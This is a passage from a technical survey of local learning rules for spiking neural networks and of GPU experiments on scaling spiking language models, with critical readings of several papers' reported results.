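If a spiking neuron's voltage starts at zero and doesn't reset when the neuron fires, a GPU can compute the voltages for all time steps in parallel. With the reset, each voltage depends on whether the neuron has already fired. Some designers of spiking language models therefore remove or approximate the reset, which makes the neurons easier to train on GPUs but less like biological ones.

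Al Mubasher and Awad argue that hardware has helped to entrench backpropagation. Mainstream accelerators are built for the dense, batched arithmetic that backpropagation uses, while sparse local updates leave much of the hardware idle. The dominance of backpropagation is therefore weak evidence that other rules can't work.

The hardware can also compute the same gradient without going backward, by keeping the derivative of each neuron's state with respect to each weight and updating it at every time step. This requires no stored history, but a layer of $N$ neurons all connected to one another has $N^2$ weights and so $N^3$ derivatives. With 1,000 neurons and 1,000 time steps, the history takes about a million numbers and the forward method about a billion. Several of the local rules below are attempts to make the forward method practical.

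### EventProp: exact gradients at spike times

EventProp avoids surrogates by asking a different question about each spike. Whether a neuron fires at all is a yes-or-no matter, but the time at which it fires usually changes smoothly with the weights. If a spike occurs at time $t_s$, when the voltage reaches the threshold, then

$$V(t_s, w) = V_{\text{th}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{dt_s}{dw} = -\frac{\partial V/\partial w}{\dot V}$$

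where $\dot V$ is the speed at which the voltage is rising at that moment. Strengthening an excitatory input makes the spike come earlier, and the shift is larger if the voltage was rising slowly.

Wunderlich and Pehle (2020), in *Event-Based Backpropagation can compute Exact Gradients for Spiking Neural Networks*, build a complete backward pass on this fact. Each neuron $j$ has an error variable $\lambda_j$ that evolves backward in time. Between spikes it changes smoothly. When the backward pass reaches a spike that the forward pass recorded, the neurons that received the spike send their errors back to the neuron that fired it. For a loss $E$, the gradient of the weight from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ is

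$$\frac{dE}{dw_{ji}} = -\tau_{\text{syn}} \sum_{\text{spikes of } i} \lambda_j$$

with $\lambda_j$ read at the times when $i$ fired. The constant $\tau_{\text{syn}}$ is the time over which an input current fades. In a test with two neurons, the result agreed with a direct numerical estimate of the gradient to within one part in ten million.

If the loss depends only on spike times, the forward pass only has to store the time of each spike and the input current of the neuron that fired. Suppose the million neurons in the earlier example each fire in 1% of the time steps. At four bytes per spike, the record takes 40 MB, compared with 2 GB for the full history. That is still more than a Loihi 2 chip can hold, but less than twice as much.

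Errors also travel only where spikes did, so the backward pass can be as sparse as the forward pass. Gradient training therefore doesn't always need the dense error signals that make the usual surrogate methods resource-intensive. The backward messages still carry graded numbers, however. In the small demonstration on SpiNNaker 2, Gonzalez and colleagues put them in a 128-bit field attached to each spike message.

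EventProp's weakness is that a silent neuron receives no error, because it has no spike time. The gradient therefore doesn't indicate whether a slightly stronger input would make the neuron fire. When a spike is about to appear or vanish, the voltage barely reaches the threshold, so $\dot V$ is close to zero and the gradient becomes enormous. Engineers can cap very large gradients, but Wunderlich and Pehle acknowledge that the method still can't deliberately add or remove spikes. Surrogate gradients can, because they pass errors to neurons that nearly fired.

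Wunderlich and Pehle tested networks with a single hidden layer. A follow-up, *Loss shaping enhances exact gradient learning with Eventprop in spiking neural networks* (2022), ran the method on NVIDIA GPUs and improved learning by choosing the loss function more carefully. Exact gradients are evidently not enough by themselves, because with a poorly chosen loss they can leave necessary neurons silent.

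### Local in time and local in space

Both methods so far need a backward pass through the whole network. A local rule avoids some or all of this, and it can do so in two separate ways. Caviglia, Marostica and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroTrain*, a survey of training methods for spiking networks, define them roughly as follows:

- A rule is **local in time** if each update uses only what is available at the current time step, plus a fixed amount of stored state. It doesn't replay the past.
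- A rule is **local in space** if each update uses only the activity of the two neurons that the synapse joins, possibly along with one global signal. It also mustn't have to wait for an operation across the whole network, such as a backward pass, to finish.

Many rules described as local are local only in time. The survey classifies 34 supervised rules for spiking networks. It marks 22 of them as local in time, but only 11 of those as local in space too. The other 11 still have to send errors across layers.

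For large language models, locality in space probably matters more than locality in time. A transformer, the standard design, has no voltages that persist from step to step, and much of its activation memory is needed because of the wait between a layer's forward and backward passes. In the earlier example of a trillion-weight model, each second of that wait required 14 TB of memory. A rule that is local only in time doesn't shorten the wait, because the errors still have to come from the output. Such a rule helps more with spiking and other recurrent models, which would otherwise have to store their whole history.

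The rules below run roughly from those that stay closest to backpropagation to those that give up most of it.

### e-prop

Bellec, Scherr and colleagues (2020), in *A solution to the learning dilemma for recurrent networks of spiking neurons*, start from an exact way of rewriting the gradient. For the weight from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$,

$$\frac{dE}{dW_{ji}} = \sum_t L_j^t \, e_{ji}^t, \qquad L_j^t = \frac{dE}{ds_j^t}$$

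The eligibility trace $e_{ji}^t$ measures how much the weight has contributed to neuron $j$'s present activity, and the synapse can calculate it as the network runs. The learning signal $L_j^t$ measures how much a spike from neuron $j$ at time $t$ affects the loss. Their product gives the weight's share of responsibility for the loss.

*Astrocyte-gated multi-timescale plasticity for online continual learning in deep spiking neural networks* gives a simple form of the trace for a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron:

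$$e_{ji}^{t+1} = \alpha\, e_{ji}^{t} + \psi(V_j^t)\, s_i^t$$

where $\psi$ is the surrogate derivative and $\alpha$ again sets the rate of decay. The trace grows when neuron $i$ fires while neuron $j$ is near its threshold, and otherwise fades.

The learning signal is the difficult part, because a spike can affect the loss in two ways:

$$\frac{dE}{ds_j^t} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial E}{\partial s_j^t}}_{\text{direct effect: kept}} + \underbrace{\sum_{k \neq j} \frac{dE}{dV_k^{t+1}}\, \frac{\partial V_k^{t+1}}{\partial s_j^t}}_{\text{effect through other neurons: dropped}}$$

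The second term depends on what other neurons will do later, which nobody knows at time $t$. E-prop leaves it out and uses only the errors at the outputs at the current moment:

$$L_j^t = \sum_k B_{jk}\,(y_k^t - y_k^{*t})$$

Here $y_k$ is the output, $y_k^*$ is the target, and $B_{jk}$ sets how strongly the error at output $k$ affects neuron $j$. In the symmetric version of e-prop, $B$ copies the forward weights from the neurons to the outputs. In the random version, $B$ is random and fixed, and in the adaptive version it starts random and changes according to its own local learning rule.

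One of the tasks in the paper shows how the traces compensate for part of what e-prop drops. A simulated rodent sees cues on its left and right, waits, and then must turn towards the side that had more of them. Errors arise only in the last 150 milliseconds of a 2,250-millisecond trial, more than a second after the cues. If traces faded with a time constant of 20 milliseconds, a typical value for the leak of a neuron, they would shrink by a factor of more than $10^{21}$ in that second. Bellec and colleagues therefore included neurons whose thresholds rise after each spike and recover slowly. The traces of these neurons last until the errors arise, and the network learned the task. Even backpropagation through time failed without such neurons.

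The paper also reports that symmetric e-prop failed when further layers of ordinary spiking neurons separated the recurrent network from the output, although backpropagation through time could still learn the task. The recurrent neurons then affected the output only indirectly, through the term that e-prop drops. This is a serious limitation for language models, where most neurons are many layers away from the output. E-prop largely solves the problem of assigning credit over time, but another method is needed to assign it across many layers.

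The number of operations is proportional to the number of synapses, as it is for running the network. Storage can be more of a problem, because every sequence processed in parallel needs its own traces. With a trillion weights and two bytes per trace, the traces take 2 TB per sequence, or 200 TB for a hundred sequences, compared with 16 TB for the weights and the rest of the training state. For the simplest neurons, one number per neuron is enough if $\psi$ is applied after the decay, because the decaying part then depends only on neuron $i$. Neurons with slowly changing thresholds need a separate trace for each synapse.

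### Feedback alignment and direct feedback alignment

Ordinary backpropagation finds the error of a neuron by passing errors back through the same weights that carried its output forward:

$$\delta_i^{(l)} = \psi(V_i^{(l)}) \sum_k W_{ki}^{(l+1)}\, \delta_k^{(l+1)}$$

where $\delta_i^{(l)}$ is the error of neuron $i$ in layer $l$. This is awkward on many neuromorphic chips. Loihi 2, for example, stores each synapse with the neuron that receives its spikes, so sending errors the other way requires either reading the synapses in reverse or keeping a second copy of every weight and updating both copies together.

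Feedback alignment replaces the backward copy with fixed random numbers $G$, which never need updating:

$$\delta_i^{(l)} = \psi(V_i^{(l)}) \sum_k G_{ki}^{(l)}\, \delta_k^{(l+1)}$$

Neftci and colleagues explain that random feedback works because the forward weights change during training until they partly line up with the random feedback weights. From then on, the feedback carries useful information about the error. An update that doesn't match the gradient exactly still lowers the loss, as long as it is within 90 degrees of the direction of steepest descent and the step is small enough. The angle isn't guaranteed to be small in every layer, however, and a larger angle means slower progress per step.

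Direct feedback alignment goes further and sends the output error straight to every layer, through a separate random matrix $H$ for each:

$$\delta_i^{(l)} = \psi(V_i^{(l)}) \sum_k H_{ki}^{(l)}\, \delta_k^{\text{out}}$$

All layers can then update at the same time, without a backward pass from layer to layer. They still have to wait for the forward pass to produce an output, so the rule is not fully local in space. A variant called direct random target projection removes this wait by sending the correct answer, which is known from the start, instead of the error. But this signal no longer shows how wrong the network was, or whether it was wrong at all.

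Neither form of feedback alignment assigns credit across time by itself, so designers of spiking networks usually combine feedback alignment with eligibility traces, as in random e-prop. Bellec and colleagues expect random e-prop to fall short in deep networks on difficult classification tasks, because the same kind of random feedback has already fallen short in non-spiking networks.

### A separate loss for each layer

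A more radical way to avoid sending errors between layers is to give each layer a loss of its own. In the version that Neftci and colleagues describe, a fixed random matrix $G^{(l)}$ turns the layer's activity $y^{(l)}$ into a guess at the final answer, and the layer learns to improve that guess:

$$E^{(l)} = \text{loss}\big(G^{(l)} y^{(l)},\; y^*\big)$$

Only the target $y^*$ has to reach every layer. A layer can update its weights as soon as it has processed its input, then discard its activations. In a large model, this would remove most of the backward traffic between chips and most of the memory used to hold activations until the backward pass arrives. A transformer layer contains several weight matrices, so each layer would still need a short internal backward pass.

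However, the rule no longer follows the gradient of the whole network's loss. Caviglia and colleagues call the resulting problem weak coupling, in which an early layer may do well on its own loss while producing features of little use to later layers. Because a local loss rewards only what improves the layer's own prediction, it would not train the first layer to keep a detail that becomes informative only after five more layers of processing, whereas backpropagation would.

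Researchers have tried to strengthen the coupling by also training the readout matrices, or by grouping several layers into a block that shares one loss. Larger blocks come closer to the true gradient but need a longer backward pass, so block size sets the trade-off between accuracy and locality.

Readouts can be large in a language model, because each must assign a score to every token in the vocabulary. The model that Tang and colleagues trained has a vocabulary of 64,002 tokens. With that vocabulary, giving each layer its own readout in the earlier trillion-weight example, which has 128 layers of 25,600 neurons, would add about 210 billion weights. Sharing one readout among many layers would avoid most of these added weights.

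The Forward-Forward algorithm also gives each layer its own objective, but without a readout. It runs the network forward twice, once on an example with the correct label and once with a wrong label. Each layer adjusts its weights to respond strongly to the first and weakly to the second. In the spiking version that Caviglia and colleagues describe, the strength of the response is the number of spikes. The second forward pass replaces the backward pass, which suits inference hardware, but the method needs wrong examples that are hard enough to learn from.

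### Equilibrium propagation

Equilibrium propagation applies to networks that settle into a stable state, much as a ball rolls to the bottom of a valley. An energy function $\Phi$ describes the valley, and the weights determine its shape. Training takes two phases. In the first, the network receives an input and settles freely into a state $s^0$. In the second, a weak force of strength $\beta$ pulls the output towards the target, and the network settles into a slightly different state $s^\beta$. The difference between the two states gives the gradient:

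$$\frac{dE}{dw} = \lim_{\beta \to 0} \frac{1}{\beta}\left( \frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial w}\Big|_{s^\beta} - \frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial w}\Big|_{s^0} \right)$$

In typical networks of this kind, $\partial \Phi/\partial w$ for a synapse depends only on the activity of the two neurons it joins. The synapse's weight update is calculated from the difference in their joint activity between the two phases, so it needs no separate error signal. Information about the error still travels across the whole network through the ordinary connections as the neurons settle.

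A network with one neuron shows the idea and a practical difficulty. Let the energy be $\tfrac12(s - wx)^2$ and the loss $\tfrac12(s-y)^2$, with input $x = 1$, weight $w = 0.5$ and target $y = 1$. The neuron first settles at 0.5, where the true gradient is −0.5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the second phase moves it to 0.545, and the formula without the limit gives −0.455, an error of 9%. With $\beta = 0.001$, the estimate is accurate to 0.1%, but the neuron moves by only 0.0005. Rounding to 8 bits would erase a movement that small, and noise in analogue hardware can hide it.

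Al Mubasher and Awad classify the rule as recovering exact gradients only under its defining conditions. The force has to be very weak, and the network has to settle fully in both phases. In the usual form, each connection must also have the same strength in both directions. Ordinary transformers don't meet these conditions, since signals pass through their layers in one direction and never settle, so training a frontier model this way would require a different kind of model as well as different hardware. The rule also isn't fully local by the survey's definitions. Although each synapse's update depends only on its own two neurons, no update can happen until the whole network has settled twice.

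### Spike-timing-dependent plasticity

Spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP) comes from neuroscience, where experiments in the late 1990s established that the order of two neurons' spikes affects the strength of the synapse between them. If the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one, the synapse grows stronger. If it fires shortly after, the synapse grows weaker. With $\Delta t$ as the time from the sender's spike to the receiver's, the usual formula is

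$$\Delta w = \begin{cases} A_+\, e^{-\Delta t/\tau_+} & \text{if } \Delta t > 0 \\ -A_-\, e^{\Delta t/\tau_-} & \text{if } \Delta t < 0 \end{cases}$$

where $A_+$ and $A_-$ set the size of the changes and $\tau_+$ and $\tau_-$ set how close together the spikes have to be. Each neuron keeps a fading record of its recent spikes, and nothing else has to be stored or sent. No rule is easier to implement on a neuromorphic chip.

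Plain STDP is also the furthest from backpropagation, since it has no loss. It makes neurons respond to patterns that recur in the input, whether or not those patterns are useful for a task. Simeone states that STDP is insufficient for learning with a goal. It cannot adjust one layer to suit another, so researchers typically train deep networks one layer at a time.

Reward-modulated STDP adds a goal. Each synapse keeps a trace $e_{ji}$ of recent spike pairs, and a reward $R$ that arrives later turns the trace into a weight change:

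$$\Delta w_{ji} \propto (R - \bar R)\, e_{ji}$$

Here $\bar R$ is the reward the network expected. The same number goes to every synapse, so the rule is local in both time and space. Caviglia and colleagues note that the comparison with an expected reward is essential. Without it, a network that always received some reward would reinforce whatever it did.

With a suitable trace, a rule of this form follows the gradient of the average reward. Suppose a neuron fires at random with probability $p$, given by the sigmoid above. The trace then adds up $a(s - p)$ times each input's effect on the voltage, where $s - p$ is positive when the neuron fired more than expected. If a high reward follows, the rule makes that firing more likely. Over many trials, helpful deviations are rewarded more often than harmful ones, so the weights drift toward higher average reward.

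The drift is slow because a single reward reflects the random spiking of every neuron at once. If one neuron's spike helped but a million others also varied, the reward carries very little information about that one spike. Bellec and colleagues describe the learning power of such rules as quite limited for this reason. Their reward-based version of e-prop multiplies the reward by a separate learning signal for each neuron, which reduces the noise but requires sending those signals.

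Reinforcement learning for language models also relies on a single score for a whole answer, but this problem is less severe there. Only the choice of tokens is random, and backpropagation calculates exactly how each weight affected the probability of those tokens, which reward-modulated STDP has to estimate by trial and error.

### Weight perturbation

The simplest rule of all treats the network as a black box. It changes the weights slightly at random, measures whether the loss went up or down, and keeps changes that helped. To make this precise, add $\sigma \xi_i$ to each weight, where $\sigma$ is a small number and each $\xi_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random. If $g_i$ is the true gradient of weight $i$, the change in the loss divided by $\sigma$ is about $\sum_j g_j \xi_j$. Multiplying by $\xi_i$ gives an estimate of $g_i$:

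$$\hat g_i = g_i + \sum_{j \neq i} g_j\, \xi_j\, \xi_i$$

The first term is the correct answer, since $\xi_i^2 = 1$. The remaining terms are the effects of all the other weights, which changed at the same time. They average to zero over many trials, but each single trial contains $N - 1$ of them. Adding up the squared noise over all $N$ weights gives

$$\sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat g_i - g_i)^2\big] = (N-1) \sum_i g_i^2$$

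In one trial, the squared noise is therefore about $N$ times the squared signal. Averaging over $M$ trials divides the squared noise by $M$, so reducing the noise to the size of the signal takes about as many trials as there are weights. A model with a trillion weights would need about a trillion forward passes for one fairly poor estimate of the gradient. Backpropagation computes the whole gradient with about as much computation as two additional forward passes.

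This comparison is too pessimistic in some cases. A model may make progress with far fewer trials if its loss is sensitive in only a few directions, because noise in the other directions does little damage. That is more likely in fine-tuning, which starts from a good model, than in pretraining. Perturbing the neurons instead of the weights also helps, because a network has far fewer neurons than weights. Simeone suggests that such methods could help train spiking transformers on devices with little memory.

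Spikes cause a further difficulty because, in a deterministic network, a small enough change to the weights may not affect which neurons fire at any time step, and the loss then stays the same. Random firing smooths the loss but adds noise. Gygax and Zenke point out that, with random firing, the variance of the gradient estimate grows with the inverse square of the perturbation's size, so a perturbation ten times smaller makes the variance a hundred times larger.

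### What each rule needs

The gradient of a weight depends on later layers, but the synapse has no local information about them. A learning rule can supply that information by sending errors or other activity across the network, which adds traffic to the links between chips. It can also estimate the gradient from a single broadcast number, but then the number of trials needed grows with the size of the model. Layer-wise losses and plain STDP avoid both problems only by using a different objective, and experiments are needed to determine whether that objective is good enough.

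| Rule | What must travel | Stored for each synapse, besides its weight | Local in time? | Local in space? | Approximates the gradient of the whole network's loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation through time with surrogates | Errors, back through every layer and time step | A running total of the gradient; each neuron also needs its full history | No | No | Yes, but with some bias |
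| EventProp | Errors, back through every layer at recorded spikes | A running total of the gradient; each neuron also needs a record of its spikes | No | No | Exact, except where spikes appear or vanish |
| e-prop | Output errors, to every neuron | One or more traces | Yes | No | Partly; it omits effects through other neurons |
| Feedback alignment | Errors, back through every layer by random weights | One fixed random weight | Only with traces | No | Roughly, once the weights have aligned |
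| Direct feedback alignment | Output errors, straight to every layer | Nothing, but each layer needs a random matrix | Only with traces | No, it waits for the output | Roughly, once the weights have aligned |
| Layer-wise losses | The target, to every layer | A trace in some versions; each layer also needs a readout | In most versions | Yes | No, each layer follows its own loss |
| Equilibrium propagation | Ordinary activity, in both directions until the network settles | The result of the first phase | No | Partly; it waits for the network to settle | Exact in the limit of a very weak force |
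| Reward-modulated STDP | One reward, to every synapse | One trace | Yes | Yes | On average in some forms, with a lot of noise |
| Plain STDP | Nothing | Nothing, but each neuron keeps a record of recent spikes | Yes | Yes | No, it has no loss |
| Weight perturbation | The change in the loss, to every synapse | The random change, or a seed that regenerates it | Yes | Partly; it waits for the loss | On average, with noise that grows with the number of weights |

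## Experiments on GPUs: how spiking language models scale

Researchers usually train spiking language models on GPUs, where backpropagation with surrogate gradients runs well. These experiments test how well spiking models learn language, but not whether neuromorphic chips could train them. If the models learned badly even with the best training method and ample memory, there would be little reason to train them on neuromorphic hardware. Even if they learn well, that hardware still has to provide the memory, precision and fast links that they had on GPUs.

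### A scaling law for spiking models

*Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (Saunders, Ren and He, 2026) measures how the loss of a spiking model falls as training compute grows. Its models follow SpikeGPT, an earlier spiking language model built on a design called RWKV. RWKV carries a running summary of the text from token to token, whereas a Transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones. SpikeGPT adds leaky integrate-and-fire neurons to RWKV.

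The team chose four compute budgets between $3 \times 10^{17}$ and $10^{19}$ operations and trained four or five models at each, 19 in all. The models had between 58 million and 1.04 billion parameters. Because training takes about $6ND$ operations, a larger model on the same budget reads less text. A model that is too small lacks capacity, and one that is too large sees too few tokens, so the loss traces a U as the size increases. At $10^{18}$ operations, for example, the loss was 3.70 with 58 million parameters, 3.44 with 139 million and 3.56 with 376 million. The bottom of a parabola fitted to each U gives the best size for that budget:

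$$N_{\text{opt}} = 0.0182 \, C^{0.556}, \qquad D_{\text{opt}} \propto C^{0.444}$$

With ten times the compute, the best spiking model is 3.6 times as large and is trained on 2.8 times as many tokens. In 2022, a DeepMind team found that the best size for an ordinary Transformer grows as compute to the power of about 0.50, so spikes hardly change how a developer should divide compute between model size and data.

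The exponent is uncertain, though. It depends on which parameters are counted, because the vocabulary matrices make up 15% to 67% of these small models. Leaving them out raises the exponent to 0.75. The exponent also changes with the number of budgets in the fit, from 0.45 with two to 0.54 with three and 0.56 with all four.

At $10^{26}$ operations, the formula gives a model with about 5 trillion parameters. Refitting it with one budget left out at a time gives exponents from 0.53 to 0.62, and extrapolating with those exponents from the best size at $10^{19}$ operations gives about 4 to 14 trillion parameters. This uncertainty matters for neuromorphic chips because memory is their scarcest resource, and we can't yet use the law to determine how much a frontier-scale spiking model would need.

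### Does the cost of spiking shrink?

The loss in these experiments is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token, averaged over the text and measured in nats. A model whose loss is 0.16 nats lower than another's gives the correct token about 17% more probability on average, since $e^{0.16} \approx 1.17$.

Saunders and colleagues repeated the experiment with an ordinary Transformer and with a dense RWKV model, which has the spiking model's backbone but no spikes. All three models used the same text, batch size and evaluation. The gap between the Transformer and dense RWKV measures how much performance is lost by changing the backbone, and any further loss from dense to spiking RWKV is due to spiking.

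The loss penalty from the backbone stayed near 0.16 nats at every compute budget, while the reported penalty from spiking fell steadily from 0.34 to 0.23 nats. If the spiking penalty kept falling at that rate, it would disappear after about three more tenfold increases in compute, well before frontier scale.

However, the paper gives two sets of losses for the spiking model, one in the comparison with the other architectures and one in the list of fitted minima. The sets differ at the two middle budgets.

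| Operations | Transformer | Dense RWKV | Spiking, in the comparison | Spiking, fitted minimum | Spiking cost as reported | Spiking cost from the fitted minima |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 \times 10^{17}$ | 3.195 | 3.363 | 3.701 | 3.701 | 0.338 | 0.338 |
| $10^{18}$ | 3.012 | 3.177 | 3.482 | 3.441 | 0.305 | 0.264 |
| $3 \times 10^{18}$ | 2.878 | 3.030 | 3.296 | 3.256 | 0.266 | 0.226 |
| $10^{19}$ | 2.671 | 2.835 | 3.061 | 3.062 | 0.225 | 0.227 |

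The fitted minima are almost certainly correct, because they match the losses of the best individual runs at the middle budgets, 3.441 and 3.256, to three decimals. The lowest achievable loss can't be 0.04 nats higher than a loss that a run reached. Random variation is too small to explain a gap of that size, since repeating a run with a different seed changed the result by at most 0.003.

With these corrected figures, the extra loss from spiking falls from 0.34 to 0.23 nats by $3 \times 10^{18}$ operations and then stops falling. Four points are too few to establish a plateau, and the baselines had only one run per configuration. But the figures no longer show the steady decline that was the paper's most hopeful result for spiking models.

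The team also trained one model well beyond the original range, at $10^{20}$ operations. It had 2.44 billion parameters and trained on 7.1 billion tokens. Its loss was 2.76, close to the 2.74 predicted from the earlier runs. Spiking models therefore keep improving at a predictable rate, at least up to this budget. The team trained no Transformer or dense RWKV at this budget, so the run doesn't directly measure how much spiking raises the loss.

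A separate fit to the 19 runs gave a minimum loss of about 2.7 nats, no matter how much compute is used. Taken literally, this means the spiking model could barely improve further, while the Transformer had already reached 2.67 nats at $10^{19}$ operations. Saunders and colleagues caution that 19 points are too few to determine a formula with five free parameters, so the fit is poor evidence of a real limit.

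### The gap as compute

A gap in nats is easier to interpret when converted into extra compute. The spiking model reached a loss of 3.06 at $10^{19}$ operations. The Transformer's loss was 3.195 at $3 \times 10^{17}$ operations and 3.012 at $10^{18}$. Interpolation between these points on a logarithmic scale suggests that the Transformer would reach 3.06 at about $7 \times 10^{17}$ operations, so the spiking model needed roughly 14 times as much compute for the same loss.

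The same calculation for the run at $10^{20}$ gives a penalty of about 17, because the Transformer would reach 2.76 at roughly $6 \times 10^{18}$ operations. These results show no sign that the penalty shrinks with scale. If it stayed between 14 and 17, a spiking model would need about $1.5 \times 10^{27}$ operations to match a Transformer trained with $10^{26}$, which is more than the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. That projection extends seven orders of magnitude beyond the largest run, so it could easily be wrong in either direction.

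The penalty comes partly from spiking and partly from the recurrent backbone. A dense RWKV model would need about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ operations to match the spiking model, so spiking accounts for a factor of about four and the backbone for a little over three. Designers like recurrent backbones because they suit chips that process events one at a time, but a spiking model could use a different kind of backbone.

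Hardware that exploits spikes could offset part of the penalty. In the study, the share of neurons firing rose towards 36% as the models were trained on more tokens per parameter, regardless of their size. At that rate, a chip that skips silent neurons could avoid nearly two-thirds of the work in the affected multiplications of the forward pass and replace the rest with additions. Silent inputs also contribute nothing to the weight gradients, which makes those simpler to compute. The remaining third of the training arithmetic passes errors back through the layers, and these errors are graded numbers rather than spikes. Even if the forward pass and weight gradients took no compute, the total would fall only threefold, which is less than the fourfold penalty from spiking alone. Neuromorphic training would have to make the errors sparse as well, or do each operation much more efficiently than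 a GPU. Intel's best efficiency figure for Hala Point doesn't apply to these models, because they were much less sparse than the network Intel tested.

### Training from scratch

Other teams have designed spiking models differently and trained them from random weights. NeuronSpark, by Tang and colleagues, has 1.16 billion parameters and was trained on 2.1 billion tokens. Training took about 14 days on eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs and ended when the team's rental ran out, before the model had stopped improving.

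Silent neurons that received no gradient were one problem during its development. In other failed runs, neurons fired at nearly every token and so carried no information. A fixed threshold has to work for both punctuation marks and rare nouns, so the team let the current token set each neuron's leak, input strength and threshold. In short trials, a version with fixed values reached a loss of about 7.1 and then got worse, while the final design's loss kept falling to about 3.5.

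NeuronSpark averages 40.0% on eight multiple-choice tests. The paper compares this with Pythia-1B, an ordinary Transformer, which averages 33.2% after the same number of training tokens and 42.0% after 300 billion. Guessing would score about 34%, because three of the tests have two options per question and five have four. The early Pythia therefore does no better than guessing, and NeuronSpark's lead over guessing is about three-quarters of the fully trained Pythia's. The paper describes NeuronSpark as retaining 95% of the fully trained model's score, but that figure doesn't subtract the score expected from guessing.

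The lead over the early Pythia is also less impressive than it looks. More than a third of it comes from a single test of yes-or-no questions, on which Pythia scored 39% and NeuronSpark 60%. Always answering yes would score about 62%. Pythia's developers had planned that run for 300 billion tokens. A developer training on only 2.1 billion tokens would choose different settings and probably get a better Transformer.

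The paper's account of the training data is also inconsistent. It gives a total of 2.1 billion tokens, which would mean only about 4,400 per step, but its batch size of about a million tokens and its training record of 479,000 steps together imply about 500 billion. Eight GPUs could hardly have processed 500 billion tokens in two weeks with this design, so the stated batch size is probably wrong. Any claim that NeuronSpark learns from unusually little text depends on that error.

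NeuronSpark is also less sparse than its name suggests. Its modules pass on the voltage left over after each spike, a continuous number, rather than the spikes themselves. The spikes affect the computation, but the next module still receives dense input.

*SymbolicLight V1* (Liu, 2026) provides a better-controlled comparison. Liu trained four 194-million-parameter spiking models and a GPT-2 model of similar size on the same 3 billion tokens of Chinese and English, using the same tokenizer and hardware. The spiking models had an average perplexity ($e$ raised to the loss) of 8.90, compared with 8.27 for GPT-2. The gap in loss was 0.07 nats, whereas the gap between the spiking model and the Transformer in the scaling study was 0.39 nats at $10^{19}$ operations.

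The gap is small partly because SymbolicLight sends so little through spikes. A stream of continuous values runs through the whole model, and an ordinary attention mechanism reads from it. Spikes feed only some of the matrix multiplications, and Liu calls the design a hybrid rather than a pure spiking network. About 90% of spike values are zero, but that figure covers only the input encoder. Liu also had not verified that the evaluation text was absent from the training data, and any overlap could distort both models' perplexities.

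The zeros save nothing on a GPU because the software multiplies by them anyway. SymbolicLight generated 22.8 tokens per second on an older NVIDIA card, compared with 91.5 for GPT-2, and used roughly three times as much energy per token. A larger version with 0.8 billion parameters was trained successfully on 48.8 billion tokens, using more compute than the largest run by Saunders and colleagues.

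### Distillation from an ordinary model

A spiking model can also learn from a trained dense model through distillation, in which the new model (the student) learns both to imitate the existing one (the teacher) and to predict the next token. *BiSpikCLM* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used Meta's OPT models as teachers. The student starts from random weights and learns to match the teacher's output probabilities, intermediate values and attention maps, which record how much each token draws on each earlier one.

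BiSpikCLM replaces far more continuous signals with spikes than SymbolicLight does. Its neurons send only zeros and ones, and its attention mechanism counts coinciding spikes. Each token takes two or four time steps, and the surrogate gradient must pass back through all of them.

The largest version has 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 10 billion tokens with eight NVIDIA RTX 4090 cards. It averages 42.2% on eight tests, while its teacher, which trained on 180 billion tokens, averages 49.7%. Guessing would again score about 34%, so the student's margin over guessing is about half its teacher's.

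That proportion hardly changes with size. The smaller students, with 125 million and 350 million parameters, also have about half their teachers' advantage. The gap between student and teacher grows from 2.1 to 3.8 to 7.5 percentage points as the models get larger, even though the largest student was trained on ten times as much text as the smallest. Students trained for longer might do better, but these results give no reason to expect the gap to close with scale.

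Guo and colleagues found that distillation raised the smallest model's average score by 1.7 points over next-token prediction alone. But distillation requires a teacher, and training the teacher, the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT, took about $1.4 \times 10^{21}$ operations by the rule of 6. That is 18 times the figure for the student, before counting the student's extra time steps.

About 18% of BiSpikCLM's neurons fire at a given step, half the rate in the scaling study. In a test on the smallest BiSpikCLM model, the rate fell as the training set grew, whereas in the scaling study it rose. Sparsity therefore depends on the design, and a model sparse enough to suit neuromorphic chips may be possible. The paper estimates that BiSpikCLM would use about a tenth of its teacher's energy, but this estimate covers only inference and comes from counting operations for a hypothetical chip.

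### Conversion of a finished model

The largest spiking models start from the weights of a trained Transformer. The most developed example is SpikingBrain, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and partners. Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025) converted it in three stages from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model that Alibaba had trained on 18 trillion tokens.

1. They replaced its attention layers with cheaper kinds. Some look only at the last 4,000 or so tokens, and others keep a summary of fixed size. The new layers reuse the old weights.
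2. They trained the altered model on about 150 billion more tokens, so that it could recover from the change.
3. They encoded its activations as spikes.

The third stage divides each activation by a threshold and rounds the result to a whole number, the spike count. It then writes that number in binary and spreads the digits over several time steps. With a threshold of 0.5, an activation of 2.6 becomes a count of 5, or 101 in binary, which takes two spikes over three steps. On average, each value in the 7-billion-parameter model needs 1.13 spikes.

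These neurons have no leak and carry no voltage from one token to the next. Pan and colleagues report their main results for models with ordinary floating-point activations and apply the spike coding to the pretrained models. For the smaller model, that step took an hour and a half on one GPU and lowered the average score over seven tests from 70.0% to 68.8%.

The earlier stages lowered scores more than spike coding did. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the converted 7B model scored 65.8% before spike coding, compared with 74.2% for Qwen2.5-7B. On C-Eval, a Chinese equivalent, the score fell from 81.6% to 69.8%. These losses come from the change of attention, so they are little evidence about the effect of spikes. The model's best-known advantage, a start-up time more than 100 times shorter on texts of 4 million tokens, is also little evidence about spikes, because it comes from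 attention that needs less computation. That figure is extrapolated from shorter texts on NVIDIA H100s.

In *SpikingBrain2.0*, Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) needed much less compute for the conversion. They converted Qwen3-4B into a 5-billion-parameter model using 14 billion tokens of continued training. The conversion and later fine-tuning together took 4,656 hours on NVIDIA A100 GPUs. Before fine-tuning, the model averaged 66.3% on eight tests, compared with 69.6% for the base version of Qwen3-4B and 65.2% for the smaller Qwen2.5-3B. Spike coding then reduced accuracy by only 0.7%.

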